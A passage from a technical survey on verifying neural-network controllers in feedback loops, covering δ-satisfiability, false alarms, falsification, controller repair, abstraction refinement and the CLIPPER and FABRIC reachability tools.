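where v is an extra variable that cannot be negative, so the second equation expresses x(1) ≤ −0.1. In the weakened formula, x(1) can be δ lower than the plant allows, and the threshold is effectively δ higher. A solution exists once these two changes together cover the safety margin of 0.0375, so δ must be at least 0.01875. For any smaller δ the solver has to answer "unsat", which proves safety. For a larger δ it may answer "δ-sat", even though the system is safe.

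With the threshold at −0.05, the system is unsafe and the solver must return "δ-sat" for every δ, so "δ-sat" alone does not distinguish a real violation from a near miss. A user who gets "δ-sat" can try again with a smaller δ. If the system is safe by some margin, the solver will return "unsat" once δ is small enough.

### Why the easier question has an answer

Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always settle the δ version if every variable has a bounded range and a program can compute the functions to any accuracy. The argument is simplest for a single equation f(x) = 0.

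The program lays a grid over the permitted region, fine enough that f changes by less than δ/4 between any point and a nearby grid point. It computes f at every grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is smaller than δ/2 in size, the true value there is smaller than ⅝δ, and the weakened formula has a solution. Otherwise, f is at least ⅜δ in size at every grid point and therefore more than ⅛δ everywhere else, so the original equation has no solution.

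Such a grid would be far too large for most practical problems, so solvers commonly use **interval constraint propagation**. The solver starts with a box of possible values, discards parts that cannot contain a solution, and splits what remains. For the equation x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, it can discard all values of y above 2, because their squares exceed 4 and x is at most 2.

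The program stops when it has discarded every box or when it finds a box smaller than a chosen size that it cannot rule out. In the second case it returns "δ-sat" without having shown that the box contains an exact solution. "δ-sat" is correct only if the size limit is small enough that the functions vary by less than δ across the box. For "unsat" to be correct, the program must never discard an exact solution.

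### What a small perturbation means for safety

For a safety question over a fixed number of steps, Gao and colleagues interpret "δ-sat" as meaning that the system is unsafe or would become unsafe under a perturbation of size δ. They argue that the difference matters little in practice, since a system that fails under a tiny perturbation should hardly be called safe. This is convincing when δ is smaller than the uncertainty in the plant's equations. For example, if the quadratic plant were subject to disturbances of up to 0.05, the initial state 0.25 could lead to −0.1125, which violates the safety threshold of −0.1.

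The argument is weaker over many steps, because the weakened formula allows a new error in each step's equations. If the loop doubles any deviation at each step, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten steps, and the reported run can end far from any state the unperturbed system would reach from the same start.

An abstract trace also describes an exact run of a perturbed plant. The trace from x(0) = 0 would be real if the plant's next state were 0.25 lower. The size of this perturbation depends on how loose the bounds are, not on a tolerance that the user chose. Here the perturbation is more than six times the safety margin, so the spurious trace is not evidence that the system is fragile.

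Sidrane and colleagues expect the difference between abstract and true counterexamples to be negligible in OVERT because its bounds are so tight. Their experiments do not really test this, since the solver found real counterexamples only for the car, where every initial state was a counterexample.

dReal, which was much slower than OVERT on the pendulum and TORA, is a δ-satisfiability solver. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, used it to verify a car that follows a straight path under the control of a neural network. The network's activation function was the hyperbolic tangent, not the ReLU. Instead of computing reachable sets, they looked for a **barrier certificate**, a function B of the state with three properties:

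- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero, it decreases along the system's trajectories.

A trajectory that starts where B is zero or negative can then never reach an unsafe state. Tuncali and colleagues constructed a candidate function from simulations and used dReal to search for a state outside the initial set where the function did not decrease fast enough. If dReal found one, they started a new simulation from that state and constructed a better candidate.

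They also call this state a counterexample, but it is a counterexample to the candidate function, not to the safety of the car. The car may never visit that state, or may pass through it safely. A wrong "δ-sat" answer is also less serious here, since it mainly adds another round of simulation and fitting.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses counterexamples in a similar way. It trains a neural network to approximate reachable sets and asks a solver for points where the training loss, which measures the network's error, exceeds a chosen limit. As with δ-satisfiability, such a point may be spurious, but the solver is reliable when it reports that no such point exists. In one double-integrator test, the solver took 22 seconds to find a point that exceeded a limit of 0.27. Further training with that point allowed a tighter bound on the loss.

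### False alarms on the ACAS Xu networks

The quadratic example was chosen to produce false alarms, so it doesn't show how common they are. Tran and colleagues published figures in 2020 that can be used to count them. Their comparison of star sets and zonotopes on the 45 ACAS Xu networks also included the exact method and a second safety property (the two are properties 3 and 4). The results are old and cover the networks without a plant, so the excess comes only from the analysis of the ReLUs.

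For both properties, the exact method found 42 networks safe and the same 3 unsafe. The approximate methods are sound, meaning they never prove an unsafe network safe, so those 3 must be among the networks they left undecided. The other undecided networks are false alarms.

| Property and method | Proved safe | Undecided | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3, approximate stars | 29 | 16 | 13 |
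| Property 3, zonotopes | 2 | 43 | 40 |
| Property 4, approximate stars | 32 | 13 | 10 |
| Property 4, zonotopes | 1 | 44 | 41 |

With approximate stars, 13 of the 16 alarms for property 3 (81 per cent) were false. This share depends on how many networks are unsafe, and here there were only three. Of the 42 safe networks, approximate stars raised a false alarm for 31 per cent on property 3 and 24 per cent on property 4. Zonotopes did so for 95 and 98 per cent, so an alarm from them is almost no evidence of a violation.

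The exact method avoided the false alarms but took 1,371 seconds for property 3 and 470 seconds for property 4, about 25 times as long as approximate stars.

In the published table's key, "SAT" means safe and "UNSAT" means unsafe, which would make 42 of the 45 networks unsafe. However, the text describes the networks in the "UNSAT" column as proved safe, which matches the usual meaning of "UNSAT" for a solver. This is also the only reading that fits the approximate methods, since they cannot establish a violation.

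The paper also tested a third approximate method, the abstract domain method, but reports its results for property 3 inconsistently. The summary table lists 10 networks as proved safe, but the text and the detailed results give 19, so the number of false alarms is either 32 or 23. For property 4, the method proved no networks safe, so it raised false alarms for all 42 safe networks.

According to the detailed results, the abstract domain method proved property 3 for three networks that approximate stars left undecided, even though approximate stars proved more networks overall. If those entries are correct, running both methods would have reduced false alarms from 13 to 10.

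## Confirming a counterexample

An engineer can test a reported violation by **replaying** it, which means running the original plant and controller from the reported initial state to the horizon, with any reported disturbances, and checking the specification. For a continuous-time plant, the check has to cover the time between readings, because the gap between two cars can fall below the limit during a control step and recover before the next reading. A safe replay rules out only that initial state. In the quadratic example with the threshold at −0.05, the run from 0 was safe but the run from 0.25 was not. A bound on how quickly the outcome changes can extend the result to nearby states. In that example, x(1) = x(0)² − ½x(0) is never below −½x(0), so every initial state below 0.1 is safe too. Such bounds are rarely useful over many control steps. For example, a bound that doubles at every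 step grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over the 50 steps of the cruise scenario.

Many verifiers return only a computed set that overlaps the unsafe set, so the engineer has no trajectory to replay and must search the initial set for a state that leads to a violation. If the verifier split the initial set into boxes and analysed each one separately, the search can skip the boxes that the verifier proved safe.

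### Random search after an alarm

After an alarm, NNV starts a **falsifier**, a component that looks for a violating run. In the cruise-control study, it searched from 1,000 random initial states.

Tran and colleagues report no "unknown" verdict for any of the nine alarms in this study, so the random search succeeded every time. This suggests that violating initial states were not very rare. If they had made up only 0.1 per cent of each initial set, the chance of nine successes would have been less than 2 per cent.

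In general, if a share p of the initial set leads to a violation, N independent random runs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

| Violating share of the initial set | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 0.003% | 97% | about 100,000 |

If all 1,000 runs are safe, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of possible runs are unsafe, but not that none are.

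Small regions are easier to miss when more variables are uncertain. The cruise scenario has four uncertain initial values, two positions and two speeds. A region that covers a tenth of each range makes up 0.01 per cent of the initial set, so 1,000 runs would miss it nine times out of ten. The airplane benchmark has six uncertain values, so a region of the same proportions makes up a millionth of the initial set.

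Violations this rare occur in benchmarks. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) lists a navigation problem in which only 0.003 per cent of random runs were unsafe. (The paper reports 2,000 runs, but a share that small would need at least 33,000.) In another problem, a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, no random run was unsafe, yet their tool found a collision in all ten attempts.

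Most falsifiers improve on random sampling by measuring how close each run comes to a violation. For cruise control, this measure could be the smallest margin during the run, where a negative margin is a violation. Simulated annealing, a common search method, makes a small random change to the initial state and runs the system again. It keeps the change if the margin shrinks. If the margin grows by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. Accepting some changes that increase the margin helps the search escape from initial states where every small change would increase it.

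A guided search can still miss violations. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, ran PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsifier that uses simulated annealing, on eight systems with neural-network controllers. It found no violations in three of them in 50 trials, although another method found violations in all three.

### Why an ordinary simulation is not proof

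If the plant is modeled by a difference equation, a replay only evaluates formulas, and the only numerical error comes from rounding. For a differential equation, a simulator must also approximate the motion between time points. The simplest method, forward Euler, holds the rate of change constant during each time step.

The cart in the TORA benchmark shows how this can create a false violation. Without the rotating weight, the cart obeys ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁, so its state moves in a circle around the origin. From the corner (0.7, −0.7) of the initial set, the circle has radius 0.99, so both variables stay well inside the safe range of −2 to 2. Forward Euler with a time step of 0.1 seconds multiplies the radius by √1.01 at every step. After 20 seconds the simulated radius is 2.7, and the simulated cart has left the safe range. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the radius grows only to 1.09.

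Simulation error can also hide a real violation. The equation ẋ = x² with x(0) = 1 has the exact solution 1/(1 − t), which reaches 1.111 at t = 0.1. A single Euler step of length 0.1 gives 1.1. If states above 1.105 are unsafe, the simulation makes an unsafe run look safe.

Better simulators use more accurate formulas and adjust the time step to keep the estimated error small. These methods are reliable enough for most engineering work, but the error estimate is not a guaranteed bound. This matters most when a run only narrowly violates the specification.

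### Enclosing a single run

A **validated simulation** removes this doubt by applying the verifier's own methods to a single initial state. The tool computes an enclosure of the run that accounts for numerical error and contains the true state at every moment. The simulation proves a violation if the whole enclosure is unsafe at some moment, but not if the enclosure only partly overlaps the unsafe set.

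For ẋ = x² with x(0) = 1, the Taylor polynomial 1 + t with the error interval [0, 0.02] shows that x(0.1) lies between 1.1 and 1.12. If values above 1.105 are unsafe, this enclosure is partly safe, so the result is inconclusive. Adding the next term gives 1 + t + t², for which the error interval [0, 0.002] is valid. The new enclosure, from 1.11 to 1.112, is entirely unsafe.

Enclosures around a single run are usually much tighter than those around a whole initial set. At the start, the set of states is a single point, so every neuron has an exact input and the network analysis needs no relaxation. The linearisation error is also tiny. Errors can still build up over a long run, particularly if the loop amplifies small deviations, but a shorter time step or a higher polynomial order usually reduces them.

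CORA searches for violations before it attempts a proof, the reverse of NNV's order. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA first simulates random runs on most benchmarks. If one of them violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis, "as simulations are not sound". If none does, CORA tries to prove safety. This order avoids a full analysis when violations are common.

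JuliaReach encloses the run from a chosen initial state, without an ordinary simulation. For the airplane and for one of the two controllers of a double pendulum, its developers started from the highest permitted value of every variable. The airplane violated its specification within 7 control steps and the pendulum within 18. The pendulum run took 0.4 seconds with fairly coarse settings. Proving the pendulum's other controller safe took 14 minutes, with much finer settings and the initial set split into 72 boxes.

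CROWN-Reach's falsifier runs simulations from sampled initial states. On the double pendulum, it found a violating run from the same corner that JuliaReach used. CORA and JuliaReach confirmed with enclosures that this controller is unsafe, so numerical error does not explain the verdict. CROWN-Reach also used random simulation to falsify several versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. That benchmark runs in discrete time, so its simulations have no integration error.

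### Searching a learned stand-in

Falsifiers may need thousands of runs, and each run can be slow. Some therefore search a **surrogate**, a faster model fitted to the system's behaviour. A surrogate is not an over-approximation, so it can miss real violations as well as contain spurious ones.

FlexiFal, the tool by Kundu and colleagues, offers two kinds of surrogate. One is a ReLU network that replaces the entire system, not just the controller. It takes an initial state, the external inputs and a time, and predicts the state at that time. The tool trains this network on many random simulated runs, which produced 6.1 million data points for an oscillator benchmark.

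FlexiFal then searches the network for an input with an unsafe output. It can use a neural-network verifier or an attack algorithm that follows the network's gradient towards unsafe outputs. It replays each input it finds in a simulator of the original system. If the replay is safe, FlexiFal removes that one input from the search space and searches again, until it confirms a violation or runs out of time or memory.

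Removing a single point leaves all its neighbours, so the next search could return an almost identical input. The successful searches needed at most five repeats with the attack algorithm and nine with the verifier. These counts exclude the failed searches, some of which may have kept returning near-identical inputs. The network method found violations in 14 of 37 problems, though 13 of the other 23 had specifications it does not support.

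The other surrogate is a decision tree that predicts how close a run will come to a violation. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions on the initial state and inputs, such as "x is at most 4.18". FlexiFal picks the paths with predictions closest to a violation and simulates the original system from random points that meet their conditions. If no run is unsafe, it adds the new runs to the data and retrains the tree. Every reported violation comes from the original system's simulator, so an error in the tree wastes time but cannot produce a false counterexample.

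The tree method found violations in 33 of the 37 problems. On the navigation problem with the 0.003 per cent share, it succeeded in all ten attempts, averaging about 148 seconds. The network method with the attack algorithm succeeded in five of ten, and those five averaged about 1,100 seconds, excluding 3.6 hours of training. Both methods use ordinary simulation for the final check, so a narrow violation would still need an enclosure to confirm it.

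### Replacing only the controller

Shi and colleagues keep the original plant and replace only the neural network. In a self-driving example, running the network took 79 per cent of the falsifier's time. Their tool, Synthify, replaces it with one or a few linear formulas. For the self-driving car, the steering command becomes

δ = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272

where η is the car's angle to the road and d its distance from the centre line. To find the coefficients, Synthify tries random changes and moves towards those that bring the formula's output closer to the network's.

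Synthify searches for violations with the formula in control, then replays each one with the real network. If the replay is safe, the tool adjusts the formula's coefficients to match the network better from that initial state. This can remove false violations in a whole neighbourhood, whereas FlexiFal's exclusion removes a single point. Synthify makes only one adjustment per false violation to avoid fitting the formula too closely to one run.

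Over 50 trials, the tool found an average of 2.1 spurious violations per system, and every trial ended with a real one. Without the adjustments, the success rate fell to 87.5 per cent, or exactly seven eighths. The method may therefore have failed completely on one of the eight systems, but the study reports only the average.

The results for individual systems do not support Shi and colleagues' view that the small number of spurious violations is a sign that the formulas imitate the networks well. The oscillator's formula differed most from its network, by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it produced no spurious violations. The quadcopter's formula had an error of only 0.10 and produced the most, 6.3. A formula can be wrong in many states without affecting whether a run becomes unsafe, while a small error near the edge of the safe region can change the outcome.

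A surrogate can support proofs if its error has a guaranteed bound. In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) model the plant as a neural network plus an unknown error of limited size. Together, the network and the error cover every behaviour of the plant, so reachability analysis can prove groups of runs safe and exclude them from the search. The falsifier then searches the rest. They developed the method for conventional control software and report that it shortened the search by up to 98 per cent. They assume that the error bound is given. If the bound is too small, the method may discard unsafe runs.

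### Repairing a controller after an unconfirmed alarm

The quadratic example shows that repairing a controller after a false alarm can make it act unnecessarily. With the threshold at −0.1, the system is safe, but the abstract model contains violations for initial states up to 0.3. To remove them, a repair would have to make the control larger than 0.15 − x(0) in that range. At x(0) = 0, the original controller correctly does nothing, but the repaired one would push the state above 0.15.

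ReachECO, from *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repairs logic circuits rather than ReLU networks. These circuits divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each. When the computed set reaches an unsafe state, ReachECO tries other actions in the cells just before the violation. If none of them helps, it goes back another step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It then changes the actions only in the cells that need it.

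In a test with a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, 1,000 sampled runs of the original controller were all safe, but verification found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. Sampled runs almost never visited several of the changed cells. The researchers say the possible violation may have come from rare behaviour that the samples missed or from over-approximation, and they did not determine which.

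The repaired controller is safe whether or not the counterexample was real, because the final proof covers the new loop and every initial state. A false alarm can still reduce performance, since the repair replaces harmless actions. It can also make the repair fail. If the over-approximation is loose enough, every available action may look unsafe, and ReachECO returns "unknown" for a controller that needed no repair.

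Retraining a neural network on unconfirmed counterexamples is riskier, because changing its weights can alter its behaviour in states far from the counterexample. In a cruise-control test, ReachECO changed about 8 per cent of the controller's actions, while fine-tuning ReLU controllers on failures a verifier had found and on examples of safe behaviour changed about 48 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two methods started from different controllers. The fine-tuned networks eventually passed verification. Another group of ReLU controllers, trained further without feedback from a verifier, did not, and none was safe in every test run.

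## Removing spurious counterexamples by refinement

**Refinement** leaves the controller alone and tightens the abstract model until the false violation disappears. The best-known procedure is CEGAR, named after the 2000 paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. It repeats four steps:

1. Verify the abstract model. If it is safe, the original system is safe too, and the procedure ends.
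2. Otherwise, replay the violation in the original system. If it is real, report it and stop.
3. If it is spurious, find the step at which the abstract trace leaves reality.
4. Tighten the model at that step and start again.

The paper deals with finite systems such as digital circuits. Its abstract model groups similar states and allows a move from one group to another if any state in the first can move to any state in the second. In one example, states 1 to 12 form four groups of three, and the verifier reports a path through all four groups. To check the path, the program computes which states a real run could reach along it. These are 1, 2 and 3 in the first group, 4, 5 and 6 in the second, and only 9 in the third. State 9 does not lead to the last group, so the path is spurious. The abstract model allowed the final move because state 7, also in the third group, does lead to the last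 group, although no real run reaches 7. Splitting the third group to separate 7 from 9 removes the spurious path.

State 8 could go into either part, because no run reaches it and it does not lead onwards. When there are many such states, finding the split that creates the fewest groups is NP-hard, so the program puts them with the states like 7. On a finite system, the procedure always ends, because each split makes a group smaller and a group with one state cannot be split. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, two other model checkers failed to finish, while CEGAR needed three refinements and found a previously unnoticed bug.

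### What changes with continuous states

In *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extend the procedure to systems that move continuously and switch between modes. In their example, a car steers back whenever it leaves the road and must never enter the canal beside the road. The first abstract trace goes from the road to the left border and into the canal. The procedure splits the border states into those the car can reach from the road and the rest. It then finds that no trajectory from the reachable states reaches the canal, and deletes the move between them from the model.

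With continuous states, the procedure may never end, because a region contains infinitely many states and can be split indefinitely, and there may be no finite abstract model that settles the question. The program also usually has to over-approximate the reachable part of a region, so it may fail to refute a spurious trace. Clarke and colleagues therefore try a fast, coarse approximation first and a slower, tighter one if that fails. They argue that if even tight approximations cannot refute a spurious trace, the safety margin must be very small, and it may be better to redesign the system. This argument does not apply to loose approximations, as the quadratic example showed.

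A more exact computation can even prevent the procedure from ending, as Clarke and colleagues show with a word puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. It starts with the string MI and asks whether four rules can ever turn it into MU:

- A string that ends in I may gain a U at the end.
- The part after the M may be doubled.
- III may become U.
- UU may be dropped.

If the program refines its model with the exact set of strings that each rule can produce, it never terminates. It succeeds with a much coarser description that records only the number of I's modulo 3. This number starts at 1, and each rule either leaves it unchanged or doubles it, so it is always 1 or 2. For MU, which contains no I's, it would have to be 0. One refinement with this description is enough to prove that MU is unreachable.

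### Repairing the quadratic example

In the quadratic example, x(1) = x(0)² − ½x(0) for x(0) between 0 and 1, and states with x(1) ≤ −0.1 are unsafe. The verifier's band around x(0)² produced a false trace from x(0) = 0 to x(1) = −0.25. The verifier can tighten the band by splitting the initial set at ½ and computing a new band on each half.

- Between 0 and ½, the midpoint tangent is y = ½x − 0.0625, so x(1) ≥ −0.0625.
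- Between ½ and 1, the midpoint tangent is y = 1.5x − 0.5625, so x(1) ≥ x(0) − 0.5625, which is at least −0.0625.

Both bounds are above −0.1, so the system is safe. They also equal the true minimum, but only because the first tangent happens to touch the curve at x(0) = 0.25, where x(1) is lowest. Three equal cells would give a lower bound of −0.083, which is looser than the bound from two cells but still proves safety.

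A program that uses independent intervals needs many more cells. For x(0) between a and b, it combines the smallest square with the largest control and gets x(1) ≥ a² − ½b. With 13 equal cells, the lowest bound is −0.1006, slightly too low to prove safety, but with 14 it is −0.0969, which is enough. If the program halves only the cells that fail, it finishes with 10 cells. The cell from ¾ to 1 passes without further splitting, and those between ⅛ and ½ have to be 1/16 wide.

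The program can also use the unsafe set to shrink the initial set. The original band allows a violation only if ½x(0) − ¼ ≤ −0.1, which means x(0) ≤ 0.3, so all larger initial states are safe. On the remaining interval from 0 to 0.3, a new midpoint tangent gives x(1) ≥ −0.0825, which proves safety without a split. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) combines this kind of shrinking with splitting to verify neural networks in isolation.

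### The cost of splitting in many dimensions

Cutting the range of each of n variables into k parts gives kⁿ cells. With two parts per variable, the cruise scenario, which has four uncertain initial values, needs 16 cells, and the airplane benchmark, which has six, needs 64. With 14 parts, they need 38,416 and about 7.5 million. A tighter enclosure that needs fewer parts per variable therefore saves far more work in six dimensions than in one. Everett and colleagues recommend splitting the initial set mainly when it is large but has few dimensions.

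Many of these cells do not need to be small. If the goal is only to find the smallest box around the reachable set, splitting cells in the middle cannot improve the result, because they do not contribute to the extreme values. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives this as the reason a guided splitting method produces its finest cells near the edges. That method, from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), uses random samples to estimate where the true set lies before selecting which cells to split.

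Over-approximation error affects a safety proof only where it overlaps the unsafe set. CARV, the method in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024), therefore computes a fast one-step set by default and replaces it with a tighter but slower symbolic set only if the first one violates a constraint. In tests on two problems, one of them a ground robot over 52 steps, CARV was faster than the other refinement methods and was the only one to prove safety in both problems in a practical amount of time.

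Selective splitting reduces the number of cells but does not remove the exponential growth. If a whole face of an n-dimensional reachable set lies close to the unsafe set, the program has to use small cells all along that face, which has n − 1 dimensions.

### Choosing what to refine

A smaller initial set helps reduce error throughout the analysis because it narrows the input range of every neuron and every plant function. Other refinements each remove one source of error directly.

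**Neurons.** Splitting an undecided ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case removes its triangle relaxation. Linear bound propagation does not benefit automatically, because it bounds each neuron separately and ignores the condition that defines the case. β-CROWN solves this by adding the condition to the bound. Suppose the program wants a lower bound on an output m in the case where a neuron's input z is at least 0. For any β ≥ 0,

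m ≥ m − βz

so a lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on m. If m and z both equal x, and x ranges from −1 to 1, then β = 0 gives a bound of −1 and β = 1 gives the correct bound of 0. β-CROWN searches for good values of β.

A network has finitely many neurons, so enough splits make its analysis exact. *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) uses this to build a complete method for networks without a plant. The program starts by using approximate star sets for every operation. When it finds a spurious counterexample, it traces the error to the operation that introduced it and computes that operation exactly from then on.

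*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses a spurious counterexample to decide which neuron to split. An attack algorithm may find no violation, and so give no guidance on where to split. The method instead picks the input that minimizes wᵀx + b, the linear lower bound on the safety margin that the verifier has already computed. Over a box, this input is a corner determined by the signs of w. In the quadratic example, the bound is ½x(0) − 0.15, so the method would pick x(0) = 0, the start of the original false trace.

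Splitting neurons does not tighten the plant's enclosure, and the quadratic example has no neuron to split because its ReLU is always on. A program can tighten the enclosure without splitting the initial set by adding a tangent at the starting point of each spurious trace. The spurious trace from x(0) = 0 gives the tangent y = 0. The lowest value the model then allows is x(1) = −0.125, at x(0) = 0.25. This counterexample is also spurious, and adding the tangent at 0.25 raises the bound to −0.0625, which completes the proof after two refinements. Tangents bound x² from below because it is convex. A function that is convex in some places and concave in others would need separate segments, as in OVERT.

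A reachable set can start small and widen later, when the loop amplifies differences or disturbances enter. The program can then split the set at an intermediate step and continue from each part separately. This tightens the reachable sets only after the split, but it avoids creating hundreds of cells at the start to narrow one variable at step 15.

### How CLIPPER combines these splits

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, chooses between these refinements automatically. It uses **branch and bound**, a general method that divides a problem into smaller ones, computes a bound for each, and divides again only where the bound is not good enough.

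**Relaxed enclosures.** CLIPPER starts from the same polyhedral enclosures as OvertPoly. Instead of encoding every facet in a mixed-integer program, it replaces all the lower facets with one flat surface and all the upper facets with another. It can choose any slope a for the lower surface, and then sets the height to

b = min ( L(p) − a·p )

over all grid points p, where L(p) is the lower value at p. This puts the surface on or below every facet, so the result is sound whatever the slope.

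For the square in the quadratic example, the two midpoint tangents have the values −1/16, 3/16 and 15/16 at the grid points 0, ½ and 1. A slope of 1 gives the line x − 5/16 and the useless bound x(1) ≥ −0.3125. A slope of ½ gives the line ½x − 1/16 and the bound x(1) ≥ −0.0625, which proves safety with a single line. This line is far below most of the curve but tight where x(1) is lowest. CLIPPER searches for good slopes with a gradient method.

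The program links copies of the plant and the controller for all steps into one joint graph, with the initial state and the disturbances as inputs. Each nonlinear function and each neuron has its own linear bounds. Linear bound propagation runs backwards through the whole graph, so the errors of the plant and the controller can cancel, as they do in other symbolic methods. Computing the bounds requires no mixed-integer solver and runs in parallel on a GPU. The controller can use activation functions other than the ReLU.

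CLIPPER uses branch and bound. It keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole problem. It takes one subproblem at a time and computes bounds for it. If the bounds prove the property, CLIPPER discards the subproblem. If it finds a real counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the subproblem in two and adds both parts to the list. Every trajectory of the subproblem belongs to at least one part, so the property holds if the list becomes empty.

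There are two kinds of split. A neuron split divides the input range of one neuron, at zero for a ReLU. An **enclosure refinement** divides the range of one state variable at any step, including the first. This tightens the bounds on every plant function that uses the variable and on the controller's input at that step. The program cuts along the enclosure's grid when it can. If the cut falls between grid points, the program extends both parts to the nearest grid lines, so they overlap and some work is done twice.

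To compare the two kinds of split, CLIPPER computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to each node of the graph. It uses the size of this gradient to estimate how much a split would improve the bound, and makes the split with the highest estimate. The estimate is fast to compute but crude, because CLIPPER does not calculate the actual bounds after the split.

On the competition benchmarks, enclosure refinements always scored higher, and CLIPPER never split a neuron. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only 7 were undecided in the first pass. Most of the error in these benchmarks comes from the plant. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method chooses between the two kinds of split when both matter.

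CLIPPER first computes a box for each step, then refines only where a box fails the check, using the joint graph over several steps. When it splits the set at an intermediate step, it recomputes the later boxes for each part.

### CLIPPER's results

The evaluation covers 12 instances from ARCH-COMP 2025, converted to discrete time. CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8 and immrax 7. OvertPoly, OVERT's verification program and CROWN-Reach solved 4 each. Four of the specifications fail in the discretised systems, and for these a tool only had to compute the reachable sets to count as solving the instance. Of the eight specifications that hold, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five.

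| Specification that holds | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| TORA, first controller | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Unicycle | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Navigation, standard controller | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no proof |

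CORA was 3 to 14 times faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and the two navigation problems, in which a vehicle turns and its reachable set rotates. CLIPPER reports each set as an upright box, which causes the wrapping effect, whereas CORA's zonotopes can turn with the set. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CLIPPER was slower. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more often, which takes time. CORA also computed the smallest final set on six instances, and CLIPPER on two. CLIPPER did better in higher dimensions, where it handled the 12-state airplane and the 6-state attitude problem and CORA did not.

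A separate test measured the benefit of splitting intermediate states. Two versions of CLIPPER each split until they had 96 subproblems, but one could split only the initial set, while the other could also split at later steps. Later splits reduced the final volume by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control. The unicycle has four dimensions and the attitude problem six, so each side of the set became only about 8 or 9 per cent shorter. The version with later splits also took 25 per cent longer on the unicycle and 15 per cent longer on attitude control, so the gain for equal time would be smaller.

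The relaxed enclosures are also faster to compute but somewhat less accurate. On the unicycle, bounding each elementary function separately gave a set 3.3 times smaller at step 15, but took 7 times longer. CLIPPER can use the time it saves to make more splits.

A physical argument can sometimes prove a cell safe without refinement. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency-braking system whose controller works from camera images. An earlier method left 3,868 of the system's 10,000 cells undecided. Even if the controller never brakes, drag slows the car by a known minimum amount at each step. A cell is therefore safe if the obstacle is further away than the car could roll, and a program can check this in microseconds.

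### Working backwards with FABRIC

The sets become looser with each forward step, so a verifier can replace the last forward steps with backward ones. FABRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues published in March 2026, runs forwards from the initial set for most of the horizon and backwards from the goal or the unsafe set for the rest. It then compares the forward and backward sets at the time step where the two computations meet.

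To prove that the system avoids the unsafe set, FABRIC over-approximates the states that *may* lead there within the remaining steps. The system is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set does not overlap any of these backward sets.

To prove that the system reaches a goal, the method needs an **under-approximation** of the backward set, which contains only states that certainly lead to the goal but may omit some. If the last forward set lies inside this under-approximation, every run reaches the goal. An over-approximation would not be enough, because it may include states that miss the goal.

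An under-approximation can also prove a violation, which an over-approximation usually cannot. Suppose the quadratic system is unsafe when x(1) ≤ −0.05. An over-approximation of the initial states that lead to a violation runs from 0 to 0.4, and some of these states are safe. The interval from 0.15 to 0.35 is an under-approximation. On this interval, the secant and the midpoint tangent bound x(1) between −0.0625 and −0.0525, so every state in the interval is a real counterexample. FABRIC uses under-approximations only for goals, but Clarke and colleagues suggest using them to confirm violations, by computing forward sets that contain only states the system can reach.

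FABRIC checks its under-approximations as in this example. It proposes a box of states, over-approximates the set reachable from the box in one step, and accepts the box if the result lies inside the target. One method finds the box by shrinking an over-approximation. Another samples states, keeps those that certainly lead to the target, and looks for the largest box within their convex hull.

For the over-approximation, FABRIC solves mixed-integer programs to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable that could lead to the target. At first it has to bound the plant over the whole operating range, so the result is loose. It then uses this result as the new range, computes tighter bounds, and repeats for up to ten rounds. This is the same idea as shrinking the initial set to [0, 0.3] in the quadratic example. On the attitude problem, these rounds made the backward set about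 200 times smaller. The final set was more than 2,900 times smaller than that of the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP, which often ran out of time.

FABRIC's advantage was less consistent for under-approximations. On TORA, Sidrane and Tumova's tool BURNS found sets up to about 1.7 times larger than FABRIC's best, but unlike FABRIC, BURNS does not check its sets. FABRIC found usable sets on the other two problems, where BURNS found none.

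The whole strategy was tested against purely forward analysis with controllers of three sizes. The times below are for the medium controllers.

| Problem | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
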